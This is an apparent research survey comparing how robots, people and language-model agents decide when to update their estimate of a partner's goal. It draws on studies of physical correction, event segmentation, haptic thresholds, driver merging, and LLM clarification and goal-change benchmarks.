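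When its confidence is low, the robot pushes less strongly towards its predicted goal, and at zero confidence it only supports the weight. It also adds more random variation to its candidate goals so that it can find a new goal sooner. The robot updates its goal estimate continuously, so the velocity error adjusts the updating instead of triggering it.

Shao and colleagues chose velocity error because a more common measure, the agreement among the candidate goals, stayed high when people pushed the robot. The estimate just shifted to match the push. But velocity error doesn't show what caused it, so the robot's confidence also drops when it hits an obstacle or reaches a joint limit. Giving way is sensible in all these cases, but only the person's push is evidence about their goal.

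Three people each carried the pot to 20 positions with each method. With Shao and colleagues' method, they took 83% as long as with a standard controller that turns measured force into motion, and applied 76% as much total push over time. Shao and colleagues' method was also slightly faster than one that was given the true goal in advance and had a force sensor on the person's side, but it required 38% more push. These comparisons test the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the confidence rule.

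### When nobody pushes

If a push means that something is wrong, the lack of one might mean that the robot's behaviour is acceptable. Bajcsy and colleagues' rule doesn't use this information, because the weights change only when the person pushes. With other methods, the robot also learns from the lack of a correction. According to Wang and colleagues, Spencer and colleagues (2022) treat the moment a person intervenes as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so the robot also learns when the person doesn't intervene.

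A robot can learn from the absence of a correction, just as an estimator can learn from the silence of a sensor that reports only when a trigger rule is met. But the robot has to guess the person's rule for pushing. Suppose the robot is bringing the cutlery. A person who is watching and wants coffee would push it away with a probability of 0.5 each second, and a person who wants the plate would never push. Three seconds without a push would then favour the plate over coffee by 8:1.

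Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the person is watching. If they want coffee, the probability of three seconds without a push is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.825. The lack of a push now favours the plate by only about 1.2:1. However long the robot goes without being pushed, the odds can't pass 1.25:1, because someone who isn't watching will never push. A robot that can check whether the person is looking at it would learn much more from the same three seconds.

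Even an attentive person may not have noticed the mistake yet. In the block experiment, participants often waited until near the end of the movement to step in, and Wang and colleagues did not analyse cut-offs below 70% because corrections that early made up only 6.5% of the data. The lack of a correction in the first half of a movement was therefore weak evidence of approval. If people step in only once enough error has accumulated, they also do nothing while an error is still building up.

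A person may also notice a mistake and decide that it isn't worth correcting. Bajcsy and colleagues' model allows for this by subtracting a penalty for the person's effort from the reward. In that model, if the person doesn't push the robot, we can infer at most that the expected improvement was smaller than the effort of pushing. The robot's behaviour is then tolerable, but another plan might still be better.

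A robot can reasonably treat the lack of a physical correction as mild evidence of approval if the person is watching, can tell where the robot is heading, can reach it in time, expects a push to work, and would care enough about a mistake to act. The strength of that evidence should depend on how often people in the same situation have corrected the same mistake. If the robot has no record of this, it is safer to leave the goal estimate unchanged.

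## How human perception and robot sensing differ in what triggers an update

A person can correct a robot only after noticing that something is wrong, and people don't notice the same things that robots detect. A robot arm carrying coffee across a table may measure its motor torques a thousand times a second. The person beside it follows the activity as a whole, and may reconsider only when the activity stops making sense or they can no longer predict what will happen next.

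### When people see a new event begin

Dividing an activity into meaningful units is called event segmentation. Psychologists study it by showing people a film of an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and asking them to press a button whenever one unit ends and another begins. Viewers tend to press at similar moments.

Event segmentation theory holds that a viewer keeps a model of the current event, uses it to predict the next few moments, and replaces it when prediction error rises sharply. *Dynamic prediction during perception of everyday events* gives the example of a hot dog cooking over a fire. It warms predictably for several minutes, but once it starts to brown, it is hard to predict exactly when it will burn.

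An observer may make a confident prediction that turns out wrong, or may be unable to make a confident prediction. Some psychologists think this uncertainty itself triggers an update, which would let the observer start looking for clues before the next event begins. Suppose a person fetches a plate and puts it on the table. An observer can predict the whole movement correctly and then have no idea whether the person will go for the mug, the cutlery or the fridge. Uncertainty rises as soon as the plate is down, but prediction error stays low until the person does something the observer didn't expect.

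Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues (2024) compared the two triggers in *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale*. They trained computer models on 18 hours of recorded activities and tested them on another 3 hours and 39 minutes. Each model received data on the actor's movements and the objects nearby, and predicted the scene a third of a second ahead. It built a library of small neural networks, each specialising in one type of event, and used one network at a time.

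The three models differed in when they checked whether to switch networks. One checked at every time step. Another checked only when its prediction error exceeded a threshold. The third ran its current network 32 times with different connections switched off at random, and checked when the 32 predictions varied too much.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the models' event boundaries with those of human viewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the typical agreement between one person and the group, the model that reconsidered at every step scored 0.44, the uncertainty trigger 0.46 and the error trigger 0.32. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The researchers had tuned all three models to produce about as many boundaries as people do, so the scores reflect where the boundaries fell.

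Reconsidering at every step gave the most accurate predictions, which fits the argument that an extra update should not hurt. But it also made the model unstable, with about 36% of its boundaries coming less than a second after the previous one, compared with 15% for the uncertainty trigger. Nobody knows whether people have similar bursts of boundaries. In a robot, these bursts could cause the rapid plan-switching that users dislike.

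People may use both triggers. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* (Nguyen, Etzel and colleagues, 2026) found that boundaries from the error model and the uncertainty model each helped predict where people pressed the button, even after accounting for the other. Together they explained about 20% of the variance. Because people agree with one another only moderately, the paper estimates that no model could explain more than 36%. It reports that 16% of the explainable variance remains unexplained, but the gap is 16 percentage points out of 36, or about 44%.

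In the same study, 45 people had their brains scanned as they watched four of the films. Boundaries from the error model were associated with changes in activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. Boundaries from the uncertainty model were associated mainly with changes in parietal areas involved in attention. This supports the idea of two triggers, although the model boundaries were only proxies for what the viewers' brains were computing.

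Other research gives uncertainty less credit. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites computer models in which brief spikes in prediction error predicted boundaries better than sustained uncertainty did. It also cites evidence that Bayesian surprise predicts boundaries better than surprisal. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. For a goal estimate, one way to calculate it is:

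Bayesian surprise = the sum over all goals of new P(goal) × ln(new P(goal) ÷ old P(goal))

A movement that lowers the probability that the plate is the goal from 0.95 to 0.61 has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.52 nats. A movement with a probability of 0.05 under every goal has a surprisal of 3 nats but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it leaves the goal estimate unchanged. Like surprisal, Bayesian surprise doesn't help a robot decide whether to make an ordinary update, but the robot could use it to decide whether to re-plan.

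### How long people hold an estimate

People often seem to hold an estimate for some time and then change it in one step. In a standard experiment, participants see rings drawn one at a time from a box and move a slider to show what share of the rings in the box they think is blue. The true share changes during the experiment. Participants tend to leave the slider alone for many draws and then move it by a small or large amount. Gallistel and colleagues (2014) argued that no model in which people revise their estimate after every draw could explain this pattern.

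The share in their experiment also changed in steps, which might have encouraged stepwise answers. *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability* (Ricci and Gallistel, 2017) therefore used shares that changed smoothly, and people's answers still changed in steps. In one condition, the four participants changed their answers every 12.2 draws on average.

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, suspected that the slider was partly responsible. Participants could repeat an answer just by clicking a button already under the cursor, but to change it they had to move to the slider, drag it and return to the button. *Perception of Probabilities which are Subject to Change* points out the same problem in earlier experiments.

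Forsgren and colleagues ran the task with 60 people, who each saw 2,000 draws. They told some participants that the contents of the box might change after each draw and did not tell the others. For some participants the slider followed the mouse, so changing an answer took little effort.

| Slider | Told about changes? | Draws between changes of answer | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to be dragged | Yes | 10.1 | 0.160 |
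| Had to be dragged | No | 39.6 | 0.314 |
| Followed the mouse | Yes | 5.0 | 0.258 |
| Followed the mouse | No | 7.9 | 0.284 |

Only the first condition, the closest to the earlier experiments, reproduced their combination of long pauses and accurate answers. The average of 39.6 draws between changes is partly due to two participants who averaged 126 and 195, but the effects of effort and information were both statistically significant.

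A person's belief may therefore have changed even if they haven't moved the slider. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that people may update their estimate of the share after each draw and use a separate threshold to decide when changing their answer is worth the effort. Fang and colleagues' drone similarly separated its estimate from its choice of target.

A robot trying to work out when a person has changed their mind has the same difficulty. It can observe only what the person does, and a person may delay acting on a new belief if acting takes effort.

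### Two drivers and one merge point

The person in the box experiment had to track something that could not respond to them. In *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) modelled pairs of drivers whose lanes join at a single point, so each driver has to guess what the other will do.

The study used recordings of nine pairs of volunteers in a driving simulator. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer. Neither driver had right of way, and they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. If both had kept their starting speed of about 10 metres per second, they would have collided.

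In the preprint version, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), each simulated driver plans to hold a constant acceleration and has a belief about where the other car might be over the next six seconds. The driver updates this belief every 0.05 seconds from the other car's position, speed and acceleration. The belief covers a wider range of positions if the other car's acceleration has varied in the past four seconds. The model combines the plan with the belief to calculate the perceived risk, which is the probability of a collision.

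The driver keeps to the plan until the perceived risk rises above a personal threshold, then looks for an acceleration that lowers the risk. If the risk stays below a second, lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver makes a new plan to return to normal driving. The model adjusts both thresholds according to which car is ahead and which is faster, because the driver behind usually has more reason to act.

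Without these adjustments, the fitted upper thresholds ranged from 0.49 to 0.74. In one pair, the left driver's threshold was 0.49 and the right driver's was 0.63. At a perceived risk of 0.55, only the left driver would act, which might lower the risk enough that the right driver never had to. In the recordings of this pair, the left driver made most of the adjustments and the right driver hardly changed speed.

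Over 990 simulated trials, the model's average gap between the cars at the merge point was 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5 metres for the human drivers. The model had 29 collisions and the humans had 28. The model was less accurate at predicting the gap for a particular pair and starting position, and speed differences had less effect on who went first in the model than among the human drivers.

Siebinga and colleagues estimated each person's thresholds from the first second of the same trials they used to judge the model, so the match doesn't show how well the model would predict new drivers. They also set ten other values by hand and tuned some to the data.

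The trigger in this model affects only re-planning. The simulated drivers update their beliefs at fixed intervals, 20 times a second, and those beliefs are about positions, not goals such as going first. The human drivers held their acceleration steady for a while and then changed it abruptly, and the model reproduces this pattern even though its beliefs update so often.

A driver's threshold is also hard to estimate by observation. Whether the driver acts shows only whether the perceived risk was above or below the threshold, and the strength of the response doesn't narrow the estimate further. A robot would need many encounters with the same driver to learn their threshold.

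### Feeling where a partner wants to go

Two people carrying a table learn about each other partly through touch. Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) studied what people can learn from such contact in *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner’s goal to enhance their movements*. Eighteen people worked in pairs. Each used a handle to follow the same randomly moving target on a screen, without seeing their partner's cursor.

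In half of the one-minute trials, a simulated elastic band connected the partners' hands, pulling with 1.2 newtons for each centimetre between them. With the band, both partners tracked the target more accurately, including the more skilled one. Takagi and colleagues compared this result with four models' predictions.

| Model | What each partner follows | Predicted effect of the band |
|---|---|---|
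| No computation | The target, while the band pulls on the hand | Only the worse partner improves |
| Follow the better | The partner's hand if it is nearer the target, otherwise the target | Both get worse |
| Multi-sensory integration | A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Both get worse |
| Interpersonal goal integration | A weighted average of the target they see and their estimate of the partner's target | Both improve |

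Only the last model predicted that both partners would improve. In this model, a person first works out where the partner's hand is. A steady pull of 2.4 newtons, for example, means the hand is 2 cm away. The person then uses a rough model of how the partner moves to infer the target the hand is heading for.

The estimate a person gets through the band can help even if their partner is less skilled. Suppose the person's own view of the target has a typical error of 1 cm, and the estimate through the band has an independent error of 2 cm. The best combination gives their own view a weight of 0.8 and the other estimate a weight of 0.2, which reduces the typical error to about 0.89 cm.

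Takagi and colleagues then programmed a robot with this model and connected it to 12 other people. They set the robot's tracking error to be 2 cm smaller than an average person's, the same, or 3.5 cm larger. Participants improved in all three cases, and their improvement did not differ significantly from that in human pairs. When they later tracked the target alone, people who had practised with a human or robot partner also made smaller errors than people who had only practised alone.

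The robot experiment was small, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the robot was as helpful as a human partner. Everyone also met the most accurate robot first and the least accurate last, so practice may have affected the comparison.

The experiment gives good evidence that people use touch to estimate where a partner is trying to go, but less evidence about when they revise that estimate. The robot recalculated its estimate 200 times a second without any trigger. Its partner's "goal" was also a moving point that both could see, so estimating it is a different problem from inferring whether someone wants a mug or a plate.

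### Thresholds that grow with the force

A person can learn from a partner's pull only if they can feel it change. The smallest change that people notice tends to grow in proportion to the force that is already there. This is Weber's law, and the proportion is the Weber fraction:

Weber fraction = smallest noticeable change ÷ original force

*Perception of force and stiffness in the presence of low-frequency haptic noise* measured average Weber fractions of 0.045 at about 5 newtons and 0.038 at about 8 newtons. The smallest noticeable changes were therefore about 0.23 and 0.30 newtons. The two fractions were not significantly different, as Weber's law predicts. Adding random fluctuations to the force made people less sensitive.

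Weber's law is less accurate for very small forces. In *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, a typical participant had a larger Weber fraction for objects of around 10 grams than for objects of around 112 grams. A person may therefore find a light touch on a robot's arm harder to judge than a constant fraction would suggest.

Designers usually give a robot a fixed threshold, set high enough that sensor noise rarely exceeds it. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 newtons. *Realizing the Tactile Internet* (2015) gives 1,000 readings a second as the typical sampling rate for touch and force signals. If the errors in successive readings are independent, a threshold of 0.3 newtons would produce almost three false alarms a second. A threshold of 0.4 newtons would produce one about every 16 seconds, and a threshold of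 0.5 newtons one about every half hour.

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a tray, each supporting 5 newtons. The robot has an assumed threshold of 0.5 newtons, and the person has a Weber fraction of 0.04. If the force on each of them changes by 0.4 newtons, the robot doesn't respond, but the person notices because their threshold is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 newtons.

The result can reverse with a heavier tray. If the person and the robot each support 20 newtons, the person's threshold is 0.8 newtons, and the person misses a change of 0.6 newtons that the robot detects. The two thresholds are equal at a load of 12.5 newtons, assuming that the Weber fraction stays at 0.04 beyond the range of forces in the experiment.

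The grip study defined a noticeable difference as one that people judge correctly 85% of the time, so they will sometimes notice a smaller one. The robot doesn't respond to 0.4 newtons because of its rule, not its sensor. Averaging 100 readings would reduce independent noise to 0.01 newtons and take only a tenth of a second. A CUSUM test could also detect a weak but steady push. Neither method would remove a lasting error caused by friction or a poor model of the arm.

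### Sending only what a person could feel

Engineers use Weber's law to reduce network traffic when a person operates a distant robot and feels the forces on it. Readings taken 1,000 times a second would each need their own packet of data. *Towards Deadband Control in Networked Teleoperation Systems* describes a system that sends a new value only if a person could feel the difference from the last one sent. The range of unsent changes is called the deadband. Until a new value arrives, the receiver holds the last one, adjusted to keep the system stable.

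This is a form of send-on-delta with a threshold that can grow with the signal:

send a new value if |current force − last force sent| > k × |last force sent|

The number k is the Weber fraction. With k = 0.04 and a last value of 5 newtons, the system sends nothing while the force stays between 4.8 and 5.2 newtons. It sends about 18 values if the force rises gradually from 5 to 10 newtons, and also about 18 if the force rises from 1 to 2 newtons. With a fixed threshold of 0.2 newtons, it would send about 25 values for the first rise and 5 for the second.

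In experiments, the system sent up to 85% fewer packets without changing how the distant environment felt to the operator. *A psychophysically motivated compression approach for 3D haptic data* extends the method to three-dimensional forces and reports a reduction of up to 90%. The proportional threshold shrinks to almost nothing near zero force, so a practical system needs a minimum threshold to keep noise from triggering a stream of messages.

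A signal that feels complete to a person can still lack information that a robot could use. Suppose someone holds a handle with a force of 20 newtons and repeatedly presses 0.5 newtons harder when the arm moves towards the plate. A system with a deadband of 0.8 newtons never sends these changes. Each one might be weak evidence about the person's goal, but several together could be strong evidence. The system should therefore estimate goals before it discards small changes, or use a narrower deadband.

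### How long each takes to respond

How quickly people respond to a change depends on how they sense it and when it happens. In *Investigating the Speed and Accuracy of Human Movement Corrections*, participants reached for a target that sometimes moved. They took 336 milliseconds on average to respond when they saw it move, and about 440 milliseconds when they felt it move through touch or their sense of body position. Responses were slower when the target moved after the reach had begun (553 milliseconds) than before (261 milliseconds).

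People can react faster to touch than to sight. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* reports a median reaction time of 329 milliseconds to a mild electrical stimulus on the skin and 360 milliseconds to a visual one. *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information* argues that the brain processes the sense of body position faster than vision. It puts visual reaction time at only 150 to 200 milliseconds. These figures come from different tasks, so no single number describes how quickly people respond to sight or touch.

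The direction of a change also affects how quickly people respond. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, people holding an object responded faster to changes that could make them drop it. They tightened their grip a median of 192 milliseconds after the load increased. They took 274 milliseconds when the surface became more slippery, and about 463 milliseconds to loosen their grip when the load decreased.

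A robot can read its force sensor 1,000 times a second, but the interval between readings sets only the minimum delay before it responds. It may also wait for confirmation before it acts, as Huang and colleagues' assembly arm does for up to two seconds. A robot can therefore sense a change long before a person would and still respond later than the person would.

### The comparison side by side

| | People | Robots |
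|---|---|---|
| Quantity monitored | How well they can predict an activity, a force or another person's movement | Whatever the designer chooses, such as force, position or surprisal |
| Threshold | About 4% of the existing force; for collision risk, different for each driver | Usually fixed and above the sensor noise, such as the assumed 0.5 newtons |
| Delay | Roughly 0.2 to 0.55 seconds | From 1 millisecond for a force reading to 2 seconds with a confirmation rule |
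| Context and gaze | Knowledge of the activity and expectations about change affect the trigger; uncertainty may guide gaze | Only what the designer includes |
| Typical false alarm | Braking for a driver who was about to give way | Mistaking friction or a passing hand for a sign of the person's goal |
| Effect on a partner connected by touch | The partner tracks a target more accurately | Similar improvement |

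Only the last row comes from an experiment that tested human and robot partners in the same task, and the two groups of participants were different. That experiment compared how much the partners helped, not what triggered their updates. The other rows combine separate studies, and the false alarms are illustrations rather than measured rates. The segmentation and merging studies compared people with computer models in the same situations, but those models were designed to imitate people.

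The evidence on context is stronger than the evidence on gaze. When Nguyen and colleagues removed either object or movement data from their 2024 model with the uncertainty trigger, its event boundaries became less like those of human viewers. Forsgren and colleagues' participants changed their answers more often when they knew that the box might change. The evidence on gaze comes from the 2026 brain study, which cites a computer model that directs gaze to where its uncertainty is highest and that successfully predicted where infants look. This suggests that uncertainty can trigger a new observation as well as a new interpretation.

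### When one partner updates and the other doesn't

In one misunderstanding in Siebinga and colleagues' simulations, the simulated driver on the left began to accelerate, and the driver on the right responded by braking. The left driver then braked too. Because both cars were slowing down, the only remaining safe solution was for the left driver to stop completely. This happened in two of the ten trials for one pair in one condition. The human drivers sometimes had similar misunderstandings, but none came to a complete stop.

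Both simulated drivers continuously updated their beliefs. The problem arose because the left driver changed plan after the right driver had already acted on the old plan.

When a person and a robot hold the tray, one can detect a change that the other misses. Suppose the person presses down with an extra 0.4 newtons to hint that the robot should lower its side. The person feels the change clearly and may assume that the robot does too. When the robot doesn't move, the person may conclude that it ignores hints.

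If a person pushes a robot as a hint, and thinks a robot that takes hints would respond 90% of the time, a lack of response favours "ignores hints" by 10:1. If they allow for a 50% chance that the robot didn't feel the push, the probability of no response from a robot that takes hints rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the ratio falls to about 1.8:1. A robot that shows when it has felt a push would help the person tell a missed hint from a rejected one.

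With the heavier tray, the robot might detect a change of 0.6 newtons that the person can't feel, infer a new goal and change direction. To the person, the robot seems to swerve for no reason. If they pull it back, the robot may treat the pull as further evidence about their goal, although they are only resisting the unexpected movement.

The person's reaction delay can also mislead the robot. Suppose a robot turns towards the mug and the person needs 0.3 seconds to react. During that time, every camera frame shows the person carrying on as before. If the robot takes this as a sign that they accept the new direction, it becomes more confident before they have had a chance to object. The robot would be more accurate if it treated those frames as evidence about the plan the person had before it turned.

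A person can also keep an outdated view of the robot itself. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* discusses whether people revise their estimate of a machine's reliability after every experience or in occasional steps, and cites evidence from Forsgren and colleagues that the steps may result from how the experiments were designed. If people do keep the same estimate for long periods, someone who has seen a robot make several mistakes may keep correcting it after it has improved. Those corrections would be better evidence of the person's expectations than of a fault in the robot's current behaviour.

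## When a language-model assistant should revise its view of what a user wants

A language-model chatbot or coding agent gets its evidence about the user in separate pieces, such as a message, an edit to a file or an interruption while it is working, whereas a robot at a kitchen table can watch a person's hand throughout a reach. The assistant may take dozens of actions between one piece of evidence and the next.

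The set of possible goals is also open-ended. A user who asks an agent to "tidy up the customer list" might want it to delete duplicates, fix the formatting, archive old accounts, or do something no designer would have thought to list, so the agent has to generate the candidate goals itself. Each new estimate can take several calls to a language model or a question to the user, whereas Fang and colleagues' drone needed only a few arithmetic steps.

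### Updating after every message

*Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a probability for each goal a conversation partner might have. Before the conversation, GPT-4o reads the scenario and proposes three to five goals with starting probabilities. After each of the partner's remarks, it estimates how likely that remark would be under each goal. The system then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and adds them to the prompt of a smaller model, which writes the reply.

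The estimate changes at every turn, and thresholds affect only how the system uses it. They apply to this measure:

confidence = 1 − (entropy of the goal estimate ÷ ln(number of goals))

When its confidence is above an upper threshold, the agent acts on the most likely goal. When its confidence is below a lower threshold, it tries to get more information, for example by asking a question. Between the two, it does some of both. Confidence can be much lower than the probability of the most likely goal. If one of four goals has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, confidence is only 0.32.

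Xia and colleagues tested the system in 90 role-play scenarios, with GPT-4o as both the partner and the judge. With an estimate of the partner's goal, the agent's average over seven measures of social skill rose from 3.13 to 3.45, slightly above the 3.38 of a version given the true goal. The agent's score for achieving its own goal also rose, from 6.71 to 7.32, but the version given the true goal scored 7.62. On the 14 hardest scenarios, that score rose only from 5.90 to 5.93 with the estimate.

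The gain may come from GPT-4o's analysis of the conversation, which the smaller model received and the baseline didn't, rather than from the probabilities. The update rule assumes that the right goal was on the original list and that the partner never switches goals, so a long conversation could make the system slow to detect a switch.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose hypotheses and score possible actions under each one, while ordinary code applies Bayes' rule. In one test, a person starts within sight of a Chinese restaurant but walks on until they can see that a Japanese one is closed. They turn back and eat at the Chinese restaurant, although a Mexican one is open. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Out of 20 hypotheses,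 the method gave this one a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, it gave this hypothesis 1.2%, or 11.9% when told to reason step by step.

The method also did well when an action was weak evidence of what the person wanted. In another scenario, a woman who liked Thai and Indian food ate other things at three of four meals, for reasons such as illness or a lack of choice. The method gave 37.1% probability to the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, while direct prompting gave them 4.7% and favoured the hypothesis that she liked plain food.

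This accuracy takes a lot of computation. The full method calls the model separately for each hypothesis, so 20 hypotheses require 20 calls for every observed action. Gelpí and colleagues suggest keeping a shorter list of hypotheses, dropping improbable ones and revising the others as evidence arrives.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A surprisal trigger needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the events a system calls 10% likely should happen. In a second restaurant test, Gelpí and colleagues compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation over ten different routes. With their full method, all seven models' answers correlated with the exact ones, with a correlation of 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the models stated the probabilities directly, no correlation was significant. Newer models may do better, but even a correlation of 0.94 doesn't establish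 calibration, because the probabilities could all be too extreme.

A language model also gives a probability to each word of a message, so a designer could calculate the message's surprisal from those, but the total grows with the message's length. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.2, the message has a surprisal of about 32 nats, even if the agent expected its content. Comparing the message's probability under different goals is more useful, because much of the surprisal due to wording cancels out.

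An agent can also measure its uncertainty without stating a probability. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that writes several programs for the same request and asks a question if they behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues' model of event boundaries measured uncertainty in a similar way, by comparing 32 predictions from one network. According to *CONTRA*, ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, while coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA*'s own method filters the questions, then uses each answer to choose the next question or stop. With all four coding agents tested, it struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

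### When a question comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They removed information from the instructions for 84 task variants and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so the experiment separated its value from the agents' skill at asking for it.

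For tasks with an unclear goal, the table shows the share of model-task pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent learned the goal | Short tool-use tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 |

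The tool-use tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so the 10% point came at the first or second action. For these tasks, the agent needed to know the goal almost before it did anything. In coding, late information still helped a lot, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its code. According to the paper's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the coding results contradict this. The figures for each injection point come from only 18 tool-use pairs and 21 coding pairs, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

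In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models from late 2025 ask questions whenever they chose, over 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average first doing so 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming about halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking more questions isn't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask software users questions that were relevant and that they could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Extra questions often failed to help, partly because the answers added irrelevant information to the agent's prompt.

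In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could question simulated users with limited patience. The user's first request was faulty, for example because it left out a detail, and the user could later change goals without saying so. Each question used up some patience, and a wrong proposal used up more. When too little was left, the agent had to act on what it knew.

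In retail customer service, an agent that never asked succeeded in 49.9% of tasks, while one that used a simple asking method succeeded in 67.6%. After the goal changed, the rates were 33.3% and 56.1%. Asking helped much less in online shopping, where the rates were 52.5% and 54.8%. One of the seven asking methods did worse there than not asking.

In one method, the agent chose its questions by Bayesian experimental design, which is closely related to expected information gain. It succeeded in 70.2% of the retail tasks, but its gain over simple asking was about as large as the variation between runs. The choice of question therefore mattered less than whether the agent asked at all. A question could also change a simulated user's mind, which violates the act-state independence that Good's theorem assumes.

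### Misunderstood from the start, or changed since

*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes SAMI, a system that revises its picture of a user when the user objects. SAMI introduces students on an online master's course to one another, based on details such as hobbies and locations that it extracts from their posts. More than 11,000 students have used it. The architecture is "metacognitive" because one part of the system examines how another part reached its result.

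When a post contains feedback, the new part compares it with descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find the step that probably went wrong. If no description is similar enough, it stops. Otherwise, it checks the feedback against the stored record and the original post, identifies the type of error, corrects the record and explains the change to the student. For example, it can replace Seoul with Atlanta if SAMI misread where a student lives now.

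Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 cases constructed from real student data. The system identified the task and type of error in 15, corrected the record in 18 and explained the correction properly in all 20. It fully succeeded in all five cases where a student's circumstances had changed and in four of the five where SAMI had misread a post. Most failures involved very short feedback, and the system succeeded every time with more detailed feedback. The record stores facts about users without probabilities, so the study tested updates to a user model rather than to an estimate of goals.

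SAMI's categories separate a misunderstanding from a change, and the same distinction matters for goals. Suppose the agent with the customer list thinks there is an 80% chance the user wants it to delete duplicates and a 20% chance they want it to fix the formatting. It starts deleting, and the user writes, "Keep every row and just fix the formatting." Suppose also that users have a 5% chance of changing their goal before sending such a message.

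The probability that the user wanted formatting all along is 0.2. The probability that they wanted deletions and then switched is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If they would send the same message in both cases, a misunderstanding is five times as likely as a change. But if the agent had been 99% sure about the deletions, the probability of a misunderstanding would be 0.01 and that of a change about 0.05, making a change five times as likely. An overconfident agent will therefore tend to conclude that the user changed their mind when in fact it misread the request.

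If the agent misunderstood the user, it should reread the original message and doubt anything else it inferred from the same reading. If the user changed their goal instead, those other inferences may still be sound. The user's wording can help the agent tell which happened, since "I meant" suggests a misunderstanding, but people say "actually" in both cases. If the difference would affect what the agent does next, it can ask.

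### Requests that change over several messages

Models can have trouble even when a user explicitly changes a request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 125 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and database queries. In one condition, the model received the final task in a single message. In others, a simulated user arrived at the same task by adding, replacing and withdrawing requirements over a conversation.

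GPT-5.4 fully solved 60.8% of the tasks from a single message and 22.4% after the conversations with the most revisions. The other models' success rates fell by 34 to 45 percentage points. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.469 for a conversation with revisions, and 0.734 for a control conversation that stated the task at the start and was then padded to the same number of turns. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss.

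StateForge uses a language model to update a list of active requirements after each message. It removes requirements that the user has dropped, along with any conclusions that depended on them. For example, if a user no longer wants to delete duplicate customers, the agent also has to discard the customer total it calculated without the duplicates.

StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly correct list raised it only to 0.549, compared with 0.778 for a single message, so more than half of the original gap remained even when the agent had the right goal in its prompt. The earlier messages were still there and may have continued to influence the answer. StateForge was not significantly better than a plain recap with the same computing budget, so the evidence doesn't show that its particular kind of list is necessary.

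### Interrupting an agent mid-task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents running on six models during 165 website tasks. Each agent began with a request that was incomplete, was incorrect or included unnecessary details, and received a correction 60% of the way through the task.

Success rates rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. The added requirement changed the average number of actions per task by less than one for every model. The models generated between 38 and about 1,700 more tokens (pieces of words), so most of the extra work went into reasoning about the change.

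In one example, a user specified a different starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the form and recalculated the route before answering.

*AgentChangeBench* (2025) separately measures how long an agent takes to acknowledge a new goal, use a relevant tool and achieve the goal. However, its recovery rate doesn't depend on whether the agent uses the tool or achieves the goal. A Gemini model recovered from only 48.6% of goal changes in one set of airline tasks, and it may have achieved the new goal even less often.

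In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the interruptions supplied information needed for a task the researchers had fixed in advance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about correcting a bad request than about people who really change their minds.

### Robot triggers without a continuous signal

Between messages, an assistant has no observations of the user, such as hand position, to compare with a prediction, so triggers like send-on-delta are of little use. The assistant can use its own results instead. If deleting duplicates would remove half the customer records, the assistant has reason to doubt its reading of the request, even though the user has done nothing new.

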